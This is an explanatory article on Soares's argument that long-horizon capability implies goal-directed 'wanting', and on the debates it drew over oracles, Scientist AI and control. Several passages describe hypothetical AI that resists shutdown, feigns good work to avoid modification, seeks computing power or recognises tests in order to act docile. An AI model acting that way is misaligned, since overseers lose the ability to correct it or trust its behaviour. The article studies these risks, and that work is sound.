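# Nate Soares's argument that AI able to do long tasks will act as if it wants things

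## What Soares argued in 2023

Nate Soares is an American AI researcher and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2023 he posted a short essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated those dangers. He argues that an AI's ability to finish long, difficult tasks and its tendency to act as if it wants something, which people usually discuss separately, are "more-or-less the same fact", so nobody should expect to get the first without the second.

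The essay came out of a dispute about predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and its researchers spent most of the next two decades on the theory of machines much smarter than people. They usually imagined such a machine as an agent, meaning a system that has goals and chooses actions to reach them. By 2023 or 2024, the institute regarded human extinction as the default result of further AI development. Soares and Yudkowsky later argued this for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025) describes the book's thesis as the claim that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

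The AI that the public used in 2022 and 2023 did not look much like an agent. A language model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers have it guess each next word in an enormous body of text, and after every guess an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. They then train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, until it responds like a helpful assistant. The resulting model could write a decent business plan when asked, but it would not then try to start the business.

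Some people taunted those who had predicted that AI would act as if it wants things, asking when they would change their minds now that language models had "turned out to be not very want-y", in Soares's paraphrase. Soares answers that the same models were also bad at long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps over a long time, with surprises on the way. His examples are a novel, large-scale engineering project and a series of long books with a lot of foreshadowing. If the same missing ingredient explains both the incompetence and the apparent lack of desire, then the lack of desire is not reassuring, because developers are working hard to make models better at these tasks.

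### What "wanting" means

Soares's argument depends on a definition of wanting. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it reliably causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. The word "behaviorist" comes from the school of psychology that described what animals do without describing their inner experience. The outcome the AI keeps steering toward is called its target.

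Soares borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if someone filled a blender with oranges, and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people could talk about its goals without any theory of what was going on inside it, and they would start to do so. Soares makes no claim about whether an AI's internal states resemble a person's feeling of desire. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, repeats this disclaimer. It says that human-style feelings may or may not be there, and claims only that the AI will behave as though it wants things.

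That disclaimer answers most of one common complaint. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a theoretical computer scientist's review of the book for Computational Complexity, objects that a computer only follows instructions, and that goal-oriented behavior in an AI is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". Soares could accept that the behavior is a property of training, since on his definition training would be the cause of the wanting, not an alternative to it. The reviewer's stronger complaint is that the book introduces wanting as a way of reasoning about AI but, a few chapters later, treats a superintelligence as having preferences and acting in its own interest. A word given a thin technical meaning tends to regain its everyday one, and readers of the 2023 essay have to watch for the same shift.

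Soares also insists that wanting is a matter of degree, so an AI can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so. *The Road to Wanting*, in the book's supplement, ranks several examples. A rock rolling downhill ranks lowest because it stops in the first hollow it meets. An object that kept changing course to get around ravines on its way down would come closer to wanting. A thermostat holds a house between 70°F and 74°F through a fair range of weather, which is a little like wanting, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

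The next example is the digger wasp. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that a wasp would drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect it before taking the cricket inside. If he moved the cricket a few inches while she was below, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre repeated this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp caught on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Each example in the series can get past a wider range of obstacles than the one before, but there is no point in the series where wanting begins.

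### Testing the definition

In 2023, Soares gave chess programs as an existing example of wanting. He sees no difference between saying that a program wins no matter how its opponent moves and saying that it reliably steers the board into checkmate. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, another page of the book's supplement, points out that asking which move would make a strong program most likely to win helps to predict its next move. Behavior is goal-directed if an observer can best predict it by assuming a target, and a chess program's behavior easily meets that standard.

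Logan Zoellner, commenting under the essay, pointed out that if someone flips over the board or swaps two pieces in the middle of the game, the program will do nothing to stop them, because it has no information about a game being played in a room. He argued that either the program counts as wanting to win, and we can't use wanting in this sense to predict how an AI will behave in the real world, or it doesn't want to win, and AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

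Two other commenters, porby and simon, replied that the program's world is smaller than this test assumes. Training sets the bounds of what a chess program can know and learn to value, porby argued. It takes in positions and puts out moves. No input tells it about the table, and no output would let it object. Within those bounds it overcomes whatever an opponent throws at it. Porby contrasted it with a system that has a broad knowledge of the world, can output anything at all, and has come through extreme training never to lose at chess. Many more strategies are open to that system, and some of them run through the world outside the board. (When someone pressed the point, porby conceded that the example was badly specified. An AI trained never to lose might simply refuse to play.)

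The replies successfully defend the definition, but they also concede part of Zoellner's point. Knowing that a system wants an outcome is little help in judging how dangerous it is, unless one also knows how much of the world the system takes into account. Soares calls the difference between chess and other long tasks quantitative, and at least one reader who accepted his main point objected to that word. The objection is understandable, since getting better at chess would never teach the program that the table exists. The argument has to be about tasks whose obstacles come from the real world, because a system must know about things like tables, budgets and people to do those tasks well.

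A more technical objection threatens to make the definition empty. Economists describe a rational chooser with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better; the chooser acts so as to make the expected number as large as possible. The trouble is that any behavior at all fits this description. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah had made before, with a creature that merely twitches. The construction is short. Let *h* stand for everything that has happened so far and *a* for an action, and define

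U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the creature would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The creature now scores the maximum at every moment because the function is just a record of what it does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out Shah's argument that, since every behavior maximizes some utility function but not every behavior is goal-directed, maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. That argument is sound. If "wanting" meant only "maximizing something", Soares's claim would be trivially true of every system.

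His definition has more content than that, because it requires the same outcome across varied conditions. If the twitching creature were put in a hundred different rooms, it would finish in a hundred different states. The function U would still assign it the maximum score each time, but only because someone wrote U to match its movements. One LessWrong commenter calls this the Texas sharpshooter's utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. A system can fail Soares's test, which is to name the outcome first, change the starting point, add an obstacle, and see whether the outcome still comes about. Shah himself has granted that the utility description stops being vacuous once one knows what a system would do in other circumstances. He adds that this knowledge has to come from studying the particular system and can't be inferred from the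 word "intelligent" alone.

The definition is still somewhat loose. If an observer can count "it made exactly these movements" as an outcome, the definition is empty again, so the outcome has to be a state of the world describable without listing the system's own movements. The definition also has no threshold. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is one outcome from many starting points, but a pencil laid across the bowl stops it. Soares leaves it to judgment how many such obstacles a thing must get around before the word "wants" becomes useful.

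### From obstacles to wanting

In Soares's main argument, a long-horizon task means bringing a large and only partly visible world into some specific, awkward state. Problems will come up that nobody foresaw, and each time the system has to notice the problem, understand it, find a way past it and then return to what it was doing. A system that takes up a new target whenever it hits an obstacle will not reach its original one, however clever it is. So a system that repeatedly succeeds at such tasks must keep returning to the same target, and by definition it therefore wants things in the behaviorist sense.

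An invented example shows how reliable a system must be to finish a long project. Suppose a project contains 50 independent obstacles, and failing at any one of them sinks the project. If the system gets past each obstacle with probability *p*, it finishes with probability *p*⁵⁰. This is about 0.5% when *p* is 90%, 61% when *p* is 99%, and 95% when *p* is 99.9%. Getting past an obstacle requires both solving the problem and returning to the original target afterwards. A system that solves 99.9% of its problems but fails to return to the target after one in ten of them finishes only about 0.5% of the time, and better problem-solving would barely raise that figure. Anyone who selects systems for finishing long projects therefore also selects for persistence, intentionally or not.

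Real projects are easier than this, since a failed step often allows a second try, and one obstacle may be much like the last. More importantly, the calculation shows only that an AI must keep the same target throughout a task, not that it keeps that target from one task to the next. A builder who puts up a bridge for one client and a school for another may stick firmly to the goal of each job without having a project of her own that connects them. An AI that takes up a new target with each request could reach the same 99.9%. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, based his objection to the essay on this gap.

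Soares's supporting evidence comes from humans. People have targets such as eating a good meal or impressing their friends, and they find new ways to reach them when circumstances change, such as when the animal they used to eat has been hunted to extinction. He thinks it is no accident that evolution produced this method, since having a target and returning to it is a large part of being able to get a good meal at all. He treats the emotions involved as a detail that he does not expect AI to share. *The Road to Wanting* describes how the method could work and why it evolved. A driver who has memorized a list of turns is lost when she needs to go somewhere new, while a driver who has learned the street map can work out a new route. The paper speculates that a beaver can similarly treat a leak as something to stop by any means that works, and can look for better twigs if the first ones are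 rotten. Even a little of this kind of planning is useful, which would explain why natural selection kept adding more. This is decent evidence that natural selection easily produces persistence toward a target, but weaker evidence that long tasks can't be done another way, because all these animals are products of the same process and none had a human to set its next target.

Soares states the claim at different strengths. The title speaks of a correlation. In the text, he writes that to imagine AI succeeding at long tasks without more wanting is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", and elsewhere that the connection feels to him almost tautological. One commenter objected to this last version, replying that a trivial claim can have only trivial consequences, and that an argument for danger needs further assumptions that are not trivial. Soares does go on to make such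 assumptions.

### The wrong target, and the off switch

His second claim is that an AI trained to achieve X need not end up wanting X. To do well at long tasks, it must robustly pursue some target, but that target may be something that only correlated with X during training.

Soares again uses evolution as his model. Natural selection favored whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that a creature passes on through its own offspring and its relatives'. The humans it produced wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. In the environment of early humans, pursuing those wants led to high fitness, and aliens watching might have concluded that humans were trying to maximize it. Then humans invented birth control, because they had never been pursuing fitness in particular, only a jumble of things that used to produce it. Soares expects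 that an AI's real target will likewise probably be "a tangled web of correlates" of what the programmers intended.

One commenter doubted that attentive aliens would have made the mistake. An Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains recipes for contraception, and people had probably been trying to have sex without pregnancy for as long as they had understood the connection. If so, the mismatch was visible long before modern technology made it matter. This would be mildly good news for AI, since developers who look closely might catch a wrong target early, though the mismatch would still exist.

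Soares acknowledges that he gives this claim "even less argument" than the first. The analogy shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. But it is a single case, so it cannot show how often this happens or how far the result usually is from the original aim. Soares still calls it very unlikely that the AI's target will be exactly the one the programmers intended. Even if he is right, a target slightly different from the intended one might be harmless or disastrous, and the essay does not establish which.

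Soares infers from these two claims that an AI pursuing an unintended goal would resist being shut down. He describes an AI that has left training and is working on problems larger than any it has met, growing smarter and inventing new tools as it goes. Its makers eventually realize that it is pursuing neither the target they trained it on nor the one they asked for. By then, Soares argues, they have built a general engine for getting past obstacles, which excels at noticing when someone has thrown a wrench into its plans and at removing the wrench. If its makers try to shut it down, he writes, they are "just another wrench" to remove.

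This is a version of what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't hate people or have a survival instinct.

The inference depends on more than the definition of wanting, however. The chess program wants to win but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it, because its model of the world doesn't include plugs. A system whose target ends with the task has nothing to protect once the task is over. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another possibility in his review of the essay: a system might have a second target, such as staying within the limits its operators set, that outweighs the first whenever the two conflict. Soares does not discuss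 such cases. He describes a system with a broad model of the world and a lasting target that nobody chose for it, and the conclusion does follow for that system. He advises against building such machines "until we do know how to load proper targets in there".

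## Why MIRI expects tools and oracles to need goals too

If machines with lasting goals are too dangerous to build, an obvious alternative is a machine that only answers questions. Scientists could ask it how to cure a disease, then decide for themselves what to do. AI researchers call such a system an oracle. Tool AI is a broader term for AI that does what people ask without pursuing outcomes of its own.

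Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. His argument, which appears on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent works out the best action and executes it, while a tool explains the action instead of executing it. Programmers can usually separate choosing an action from executing it, so Karnofsky saw no need to write the code for executing actions in a superhuman AI.

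Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not yet a design. On a hard enough problem, people can't check the suggestion. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein will even fold as predicted. Yudkowsky allowed that an oracle might turn out to be the best design, but his main point was that making one safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe. That left open whether an oracle could do the most valuable work, and Soares later argued that it couldn't.

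### A reasoner as a compressed plan

Soares made this argument about the size of a complete plan in a comment that predates the 2023 essay, and a participant in the essay's discussion quoted it against Christiano. The world is large and full of surprises, so a plan written entirely in advance has to contain a response to everything that might happen.

Suppose a research project consists of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A plan that covers every possible sequence of results has 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion, and whoever writes it has to choose an experiment about 1.7 billion times. A researcher who waits for each result before choosing the next experiment makes 20 choices.

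Soares thinks such a plan would be even harder to write than to store. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the concepts that led to the experiment. Whoever writes a complete plan would have to do this rethinking in advance for every possible result, although almost none of them will occur. "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans", he writes. A short instruction to do some science and digest the actual results can replace the whole tree, but only if something can digest them.

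He then lists the four things that an oracle could return to someone who asks it for a plan of this kind:

- It reports that it found no plan, which makes it about as useful as a rock.
- It runs out of memory or time, which is no more useful.
- It returns a plan that includes running a reasoner while the project is under way. That reasoner is then the system that people have to make safe.
- It asks for observations as they come in, and each time returns one action whose purpose people can't easily see. The oracle is now steering the project, and Soares thinks that the word "oracle" only makes people feel safer than they are.

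If an oracle's plan includes a reasoner, the oracle would ideally produce a clean design for it, with the goals in plain view. Soares replies that clean designs for minds are harder to find than messy ones, so somebody would probably build a messy and dangerous AI before an oracle could invent a clean one. One reader imagined a world in which a safe design is only slightly too hard for a small human team and a mediocre AI finds it first. The reader then became less confident of this, because it needed several separate things to go right.

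Soares's example is chess, where no program can list all its moves before the game starts. Readers tested this by asking whether a perfect book could teach a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One supposed the beginner could memorize 1,000 moves. Even if each move in a 40-move line were 98% certain to go as the book predicted, the whole line would come up only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Another reader thought the book might instead teach a hundred new concepts as useful as "development" or "pressure". That kind of book seems more promising, but it would work by making the beginner a better reasoner, so winning would still require a good reasoner.

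The argument only works if different branches of the tree need different responses. If every result calls for the same rule, such as raising the dose until the tumor shrinks, one sentence covers all 3.5 billion branches. Soares concedes something close to this when he says that enormous amounts of fast trial and error might cure cancer. He doesn't think that approach would work for any "pivotal act", MIRI's term for a step big enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI projects.

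More seriously, the argument shows only that reasoning has to happen during the project, not that the reasoner has a target of its own. People could ask a new question at every step, as Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, proposed in reply.

### Commercial demand and the ability itself

MIRI's position statement *The Problem*, first published in December 2024, gives two reasons to expect superhuman AI to pursue goals. The commercial reason is that goal-oriented behavior is useful and the leading companies are trying to produce it. The "deeper reason" is that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

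If commercial demand were the only reason for building agents, companies or governments could decide differently and still have very capable tools. Karnofsky argued along these lines in 2012. He wrote that a programmer who releases an agent to win a race is ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy is security measures that stop people from doing it. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was underestimating the demand. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds without asking anyone, because getting human approval usually isn't worth it.

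The commercial reason is now hard to dispute. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio thinks developers can build highly capable systems without goals, yet *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, begins by observing that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building agents. The disagreement is about the deeper reason. If that reason is correct, a government that banned goal-directed AI would also ban the abilities people most want from AI.

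MIRI argues that long tasks, as in the example of the 50 obstacles, take both skill at solving problems and a disposition to return to the target. It calls goal-directedness "very close to necessary" for superintelligence. Goal-directedness isn't sufficient, because the chess program Stockfish has both the skill and the disposition but isn't a superintelligence.

The third chapter of Soares and Yudkowsky's book makes a similar claim in terms of cause and effect. According to *Learning to Want*, the chapter's online introduction, developers who make an AI capable enough will usually also make it want things, whether or not they mean to. This is easier to defend than the claim that capability and wanting are essentially the same thing, because it allows for exceptions, and a carefully designed oracle might be one.

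### Why training might produce goals that nobody asked for

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make a much longer version of the argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), which they present as their own view and not MIRI's. They discuss AI that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call such work outcome-oriented, because the people who want it done can describe the result but not the steps. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer, so an AI asked to do it would have to work out the steps itself, like someone asked to bake a cake without a recipe.

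The obstacles in this kind of work are also new and varied. Manhattan Project scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate results that are too hard to calculate directly. Nobody could have taught them the technique beforehand.

Gillen and Barnett consider two ways a trained AI could handle obstacles. It could store a solution to every obstacle in advance, or it could store the outcome it is working toward and find a solution when an obstacle appears. The first method uses computation on obstacles that never arise and fails when a new kind appears, so training that rewards success on varied tasks should favor the second. This resembles Soares's argument about the tree, except that here the tree would have to fit inside the AI. Gillen and Barnett's argument is a reason to think that developers who only wanted a competent problem-solver might get one that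 pursues outcomes.

They also define a goal of this kind mathematically. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *G* the event that the AI reaches its goal. The goal is "consequentialist" if

P(*G* | *s*, *a*) = P(*G* | *s*).

When an AI's goal is about outcomes, its success depends only on how things turn out, whatever it did along the way. A constraint such as "always act kindly" applies to the actions themselves. Gillen and Barnett expect real systems to have both, and they say explicitly that a capable AI need not pursue its goal by any means necessary. They worry that simple constraints fail when a clever system searches for ways around them. For instance, an AI forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell.

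The argument is weakest where it moves from ability to behavior. Gillen and Barnett first argue that such an AI must be *capable* of choosing actions to achieve an outcome, and later that its behavior will be well described as pursuing outcomes. A chess teacher can find the best move for either side without caring who wins. An AI might likewise be very good at finding ways to achieve outcomes but do so only when asked. Their argument does give good reason to think that some part of the system keeps track of the outcome while it works, but that target, like the builder's, might last only as long as the job.

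Their further argument against keeping people closely involved is that long projects require learning. If humans decide what the AI should learn next, they need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge, so the project moves at little more than human speed. If they simply approve whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is directing its own education through them. This argument is about delay, and it leaves open how much delay people would accept in return for safety.

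### Designs, true answers and instructions

Eli Tyre, commenting under the 2023 essay, was inclined to accept Soares's argument for planning tasks but not for design tasks. A rocket has to work in the real world, but designing one might not require interacting with the world. An AI could produce a design in a single pass through its network, much as language models often answer a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, find out what they had left out of the specification, and ask the AI again, so the humans would be the ones who kept working toward the goal.

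Tyre also thought Yudkowsky would answer that superhuman engineering in one pass is implausible, or at least not the first way anyone will manage it, because designers work by trying an idea, seeing how it fails and trying another. On this view, designers who do this in their heads still meet obstacles and return to a target. Tyre found this argument less convincing as language models improved, since a large enough network might do by intuition what people can do only by slow deliberation.

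Later developments support Yudkowsky's view of how difficult design work gets done. MIRI points to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that thinks and plans more than its predecessors and also behaves more tenaciously. But a model that revises a design for an hour and then hands it over needs a goal only for that hour. Tyre's division of labor between the AI and the engineers could therefore still work, even if he was wrong that the AI could produce the design in a single pass.

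Another defense of oracles comes from a commenter in a separate LessWrong discussion, who rejected the idea that an oracle becomes as much of an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. The commenter argued that agents are worrying because they choose outputs that will cause a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. If the users of an advice machine decide to do the opposite of whatever it recommends, an agent that knows this will change its recommendation to get the outcome anyway. An oracle that chooses its answers for their truth will give the same answer as before, and the users will get a different outcome.

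Someone replied that people will often use an oracle in very predictable ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then using that code. They asked whether an oracle trained only for truth might still end up steering the world when people use it so directly. The defender had already conceded part of this. He thought that software that feeds an oracle's answers back into the world in a loop could easily create a dangerous agent, but that asking for a written plan was much less worrying. The test of doing the opposite is useful because it separates the oracle from the system around it, so the oracle can pass even if the robot that runs on its answers fails.

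The reviewer for Computational Complexity objects that computers only follow instructions, and warns against treating a program's complexity as evidence of desires. The reviewer cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can predict a program's interesting behavior from its code. One commenter asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. Another mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing by its physics, by its design or by the goals one attributes to it. If people can't predict a program's behavior from its code, attributing goals to it may be the best method they have left. The reviewer's objection doesn't help to tell tools from agents, since Stockfish, Google Maps and a machine that resists shutdown all follow instructions.

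### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal is the most developed attempt to build the kind of system MIRI doubts is possible. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system is able to do. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

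Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a formal argument for its safety. Its core is a predictor. Given a statement *y* and some context *x*, it estimates the probability that *y* is true, and training pushes this estimate toward the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out:

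- The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor can then learn that people lie, scheme and fear death as facts to explain, without learning to imitate them.
- Training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world because of its answers. The authors call this consequence invariance.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

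P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The authors group possible predictors by how much error they make. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. To use invented figures, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The authors argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that would lead toward that pattern. They measure neither number, and they specify what the data-labeling system must do but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

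MIRI's older writing challenges this design. Karnofsky quoted Yudkowsky's claim that even a machine which only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what to find out and which ideas to pursue. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to search databases and run programs, but any learned part that chooses these steps should be judged only by whether it makes predictions more accurate. Accuracy could be called a goal, but they answer that it gives the predictor no reason to change the world, because training never rewards it for making the world easier to predict. They acknowledge that something inside the network might still pursue a hidden aim while giving coherent explanations, and they rely on the theorem to argue that this is improbable.

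Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem for any oracle. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast that it will survive might also come true. Since either forecast could turn out to be true, the oracle needs another way to choose between them. In Scientist AI, ordinary software around the predictor chooses using rules that people can inspect. The software also withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that giving it would be too likely to cause harm.

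Any action the system takes also goes through this software. On a long project, the system would work much like the oracle that receives observations and recommends one step at a time. By Soares's behaviorist definition, the whole system would want the project to succeed if it kept overcoming obstacles until the project succeeded. Bengio and colleagues could accept this, because they aim to put the target in code that people can read rather than in a network they can't. Their design therefore challenges the idea that a very intelligent component must have goals, but not the idea that a system able to finish long tasks must steer toward an outcome.

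It is also unclear how capable such a system would be. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent out of scope, and they warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove. That kind of training is an obvious way to make a system good at long tasks. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*. The first use will be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. A guardrail can be useful without being able to carry out a long project, so its success would not show whether an AI without goals could do so.

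## Whether the wanting would be under human control

Even Scientist AI would steer toward an outcome once people put it to work on a long project, so a lot depends on who chooses the outcome and whether they can change it later. Christiano raised this problem in the comments under Soares's essay. He began with a system that is good at identifying which action would produce the most X, such as a company's profits. Its advice will take account of obstacles, because advice that ignored them would be bad. But someone could ask the same system which action would produce the most Y, such as trees in the company's home town. If the new advice is just as good, the system is probably just skilled at working out what actions lead to, rather than attached to profits.

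By late 2023, developers were already using language models this way. They wrote scaffolds, ordinary programs that call a language model repeatedly and turn its answers into actions. A scaffold can give the model a goal, report each setback and carry out its next suggestion. Christiano pointed out that these agents return to a target when something gets in the way, so by Soares's definition they already want things. Yet their users can change the target by typing a different prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually assume that people can't control what it wants and can't test it.

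He therefore accused Soares of equivocating between two statements. The first is that an AI which completes a long task must, by definition, have wanted to complete it. The second is that an AI which wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures. Together they seem to prove that any AI able to do long tasks will undermine safety measures. But "wants" in the first statement covers an agent that its user can redirect with a sentence, while in the second it means continuing to pursue a goal against the user's wishes.

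The objection is sound, although Soares doesn't rely on the word alone. If Christiano is right, nearly all the danger depends on Soares's separate and thinly argued claim that the AI's target will probably be wrong.

### What would count as evidence

Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI won't be able to do until it wants things, and asked whether an individual human could do it. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing similar posts after AI had made research ten times faster. Soares's example of a book series with foreshadowing didn't impress him, because a writer, human or not, can decide what will happen, make a note of it and then plant the hints.

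Other readers tried to answer. One quoted a test Soares had suggested earlier, which was to train a model on nothing written after 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it realizes that good outcomes are too hard to list directly and proposes specifying them indirectly. That would test original thinking, but it is unclear what it would reveal about wanting. Another reader thought that an AI that sped up research tenfold by itself would certainly count, because a system that can get past so many obstacles can also get past the limits people place on it. A third expected to see wanting in any AI that could reliably trade on its own behalf rather than someone else's.

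Soares uses "wanting" to mean finishing a task despite obstacles, so no task could meet Christiano's demand under that meaning. The demand makes sense only for the stronger meaning, and it then requires a way to measure wanting separately from success, such as observing what the AI does when someone withdraws the request.

Christiano also made a rival claim about reinforcement learning, a kind of training that automatically strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, called reward. He argued that a system which earns high reward in many situations is likely to want one of three things: reward itself, something that consistently accompanied reward, or something that earning reward helped it get during training. For example, an AI trained on customers' ratings might want high ratings or cheerful customers. It might also want something unrelated, and earn good ratings so that its developers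 wouldn't change it.

Christiano expects this tendency to grow with competence, whatever the length of the task. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, told him that this sounded like a stronger version of Soares's view. It may well be a stronger reason for concern, since a request doesn't fully control a system that wants reward under every request. In practice, the two views differ on what counts as evidence today. Soares can dismiss a docile model that is bad at long tasks, but Christiano thinks every new language model is evidence, and that people who had predicted agents should already have changed their minds somewhat.

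### Two systems that do the same work

In an invented example, a company owns two AI systems. System A pursues whatever people currently ask for. System B pursues control over as much computing power as possible, whatever the request, and does good work because people would replace it if it didn't. The company asks each system to build a vaccine factory. Both finish, even though a supplier goes bankrupt and a flood ruins the first site.

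An AI that reliably brings about whatever outcome it is asked for meets Soares's definition of wanting, and so does an AI that reliably brings about one fixed outcome, such as getting more computing power. But only the second has a lasting reason to resist correction. The first would treat an order to stop as another request, while the second would lose its chance of getting more computing power if it stopped.

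A's good behavior depends on how it treats a request. If it adopted the factory as its own goal until construction was finished, it would treat an order to stop halfway as an obstacle, like the flood. A system can therefore accept a new target between jobs and still resist interruption during one. To be safe, A has to follow the *current* instruction and care about the factory only because that instruction mentions it.

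The company can't tell from the finished factories which system is which. Changing the request may not help either, since B can switch jobs as readily as A when it loses little by switching. But the company could compare unrelated projects. If a factory, a school and a piece of tax software all end with a surplus of servers, the system was probably pursuing one target in all three. The company could also ask the system to give up some servers and watch for delays and excuses. Researchers could read the system's written reasoning, or look inside the network for a goal that stays active whatever the request. Most of these checks work better if someone already has an idea of what Z might be.

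Suppose A passes every test, while B passes each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then *n* passes multiply the odds that the system is A rather than B by 1/*q*ⁿ. If *q* is 0.9, fifty passes multiply the odds by about 194. But if B can always recognize a test, *q* is 1, and passing is no evidence that the system is A.

MIRI expects the second situation from very capable AI. It argues that an AI can act docile when that is convenient without being docile. It compares the AI to someone who may receive great power. You learn nothing from watching how that person uses power in a board game if they know you are watching. This is a good reason to distrust easy tests, but it doesn't make the second situation more likely than the first.

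### Wanting something, and wanting something else

Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that an AI would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt told it to want and people could read and control its wants, but that it would still want things. He pointed out that Soares's title doesn't say that the ability to do long tasks correlates with "hidden uncontrollable wanting". He proposed establishing first that ability and wanting go together, and only then arguing about whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want.

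This defense of the first claim is reasonable, but it makes the claim much less alarming. One critic replied that if this was all Soares meant, he could have written a better essay by showing language-model agents achieving goals and warning that more competent ones would be scary if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said he gave people almost exactly this pitch himself.

A commenter remarked that he could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Rob Bensinger, one of Soares's colleagues at MIRI, replied that this shows only that one can do X without wanting Y, when the question was whether one can do X without wanting *anything*. Soares accepts that a system can work toward X while wanting something else, and his claim about wrong targets depends on it. A person who answers a question about destroying the world presumably has other goals that answering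 serves. Bensinger expected the same of an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions, and he thought it unlikely that answering questions would be its main goal.

The distinction is correct, but the prediction about AI needs more support. People have goals beyond the question they are answering because evolution and upbringing gave them those goals beforehand. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether training gives an AI goals of that kind. Another commenter replied to Bensinger that a system able to explain solutions would not necessarily remove an obstacle that kept it from explaining them.

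A further reply attempts to state Soares's side, though its author didn't fully accept the argument. It suggests that the language model might have no goals while the model and its scaffold together pursue one, as with an oracle whose answers feed back into the world in a loop. As problems get harder, developers have a reason to let the combined system handle more obstacles by itself. Knowing that the model is like A would then not be enough.

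### Reviewing the work every hour

Greenblatt tried to describe a system that could do long tasks without this kind of danger. People would ask the AI at each step what a good next action would be, instead of asking for a complete plan.

Training matters too, since an AI that works in single steps may still come to want a distant outcome if it is trained to produce one. Greenblatt therefore suggested process-based feedback, in which reviewers rate short stretches of work on whether they look sensible, regardless of whether the project eventually succeeds. In his example, a developer wants an AI to accomplish objectives over six months, and a person reviews one hour of its actions and rates how good they seem for the long-term objective.

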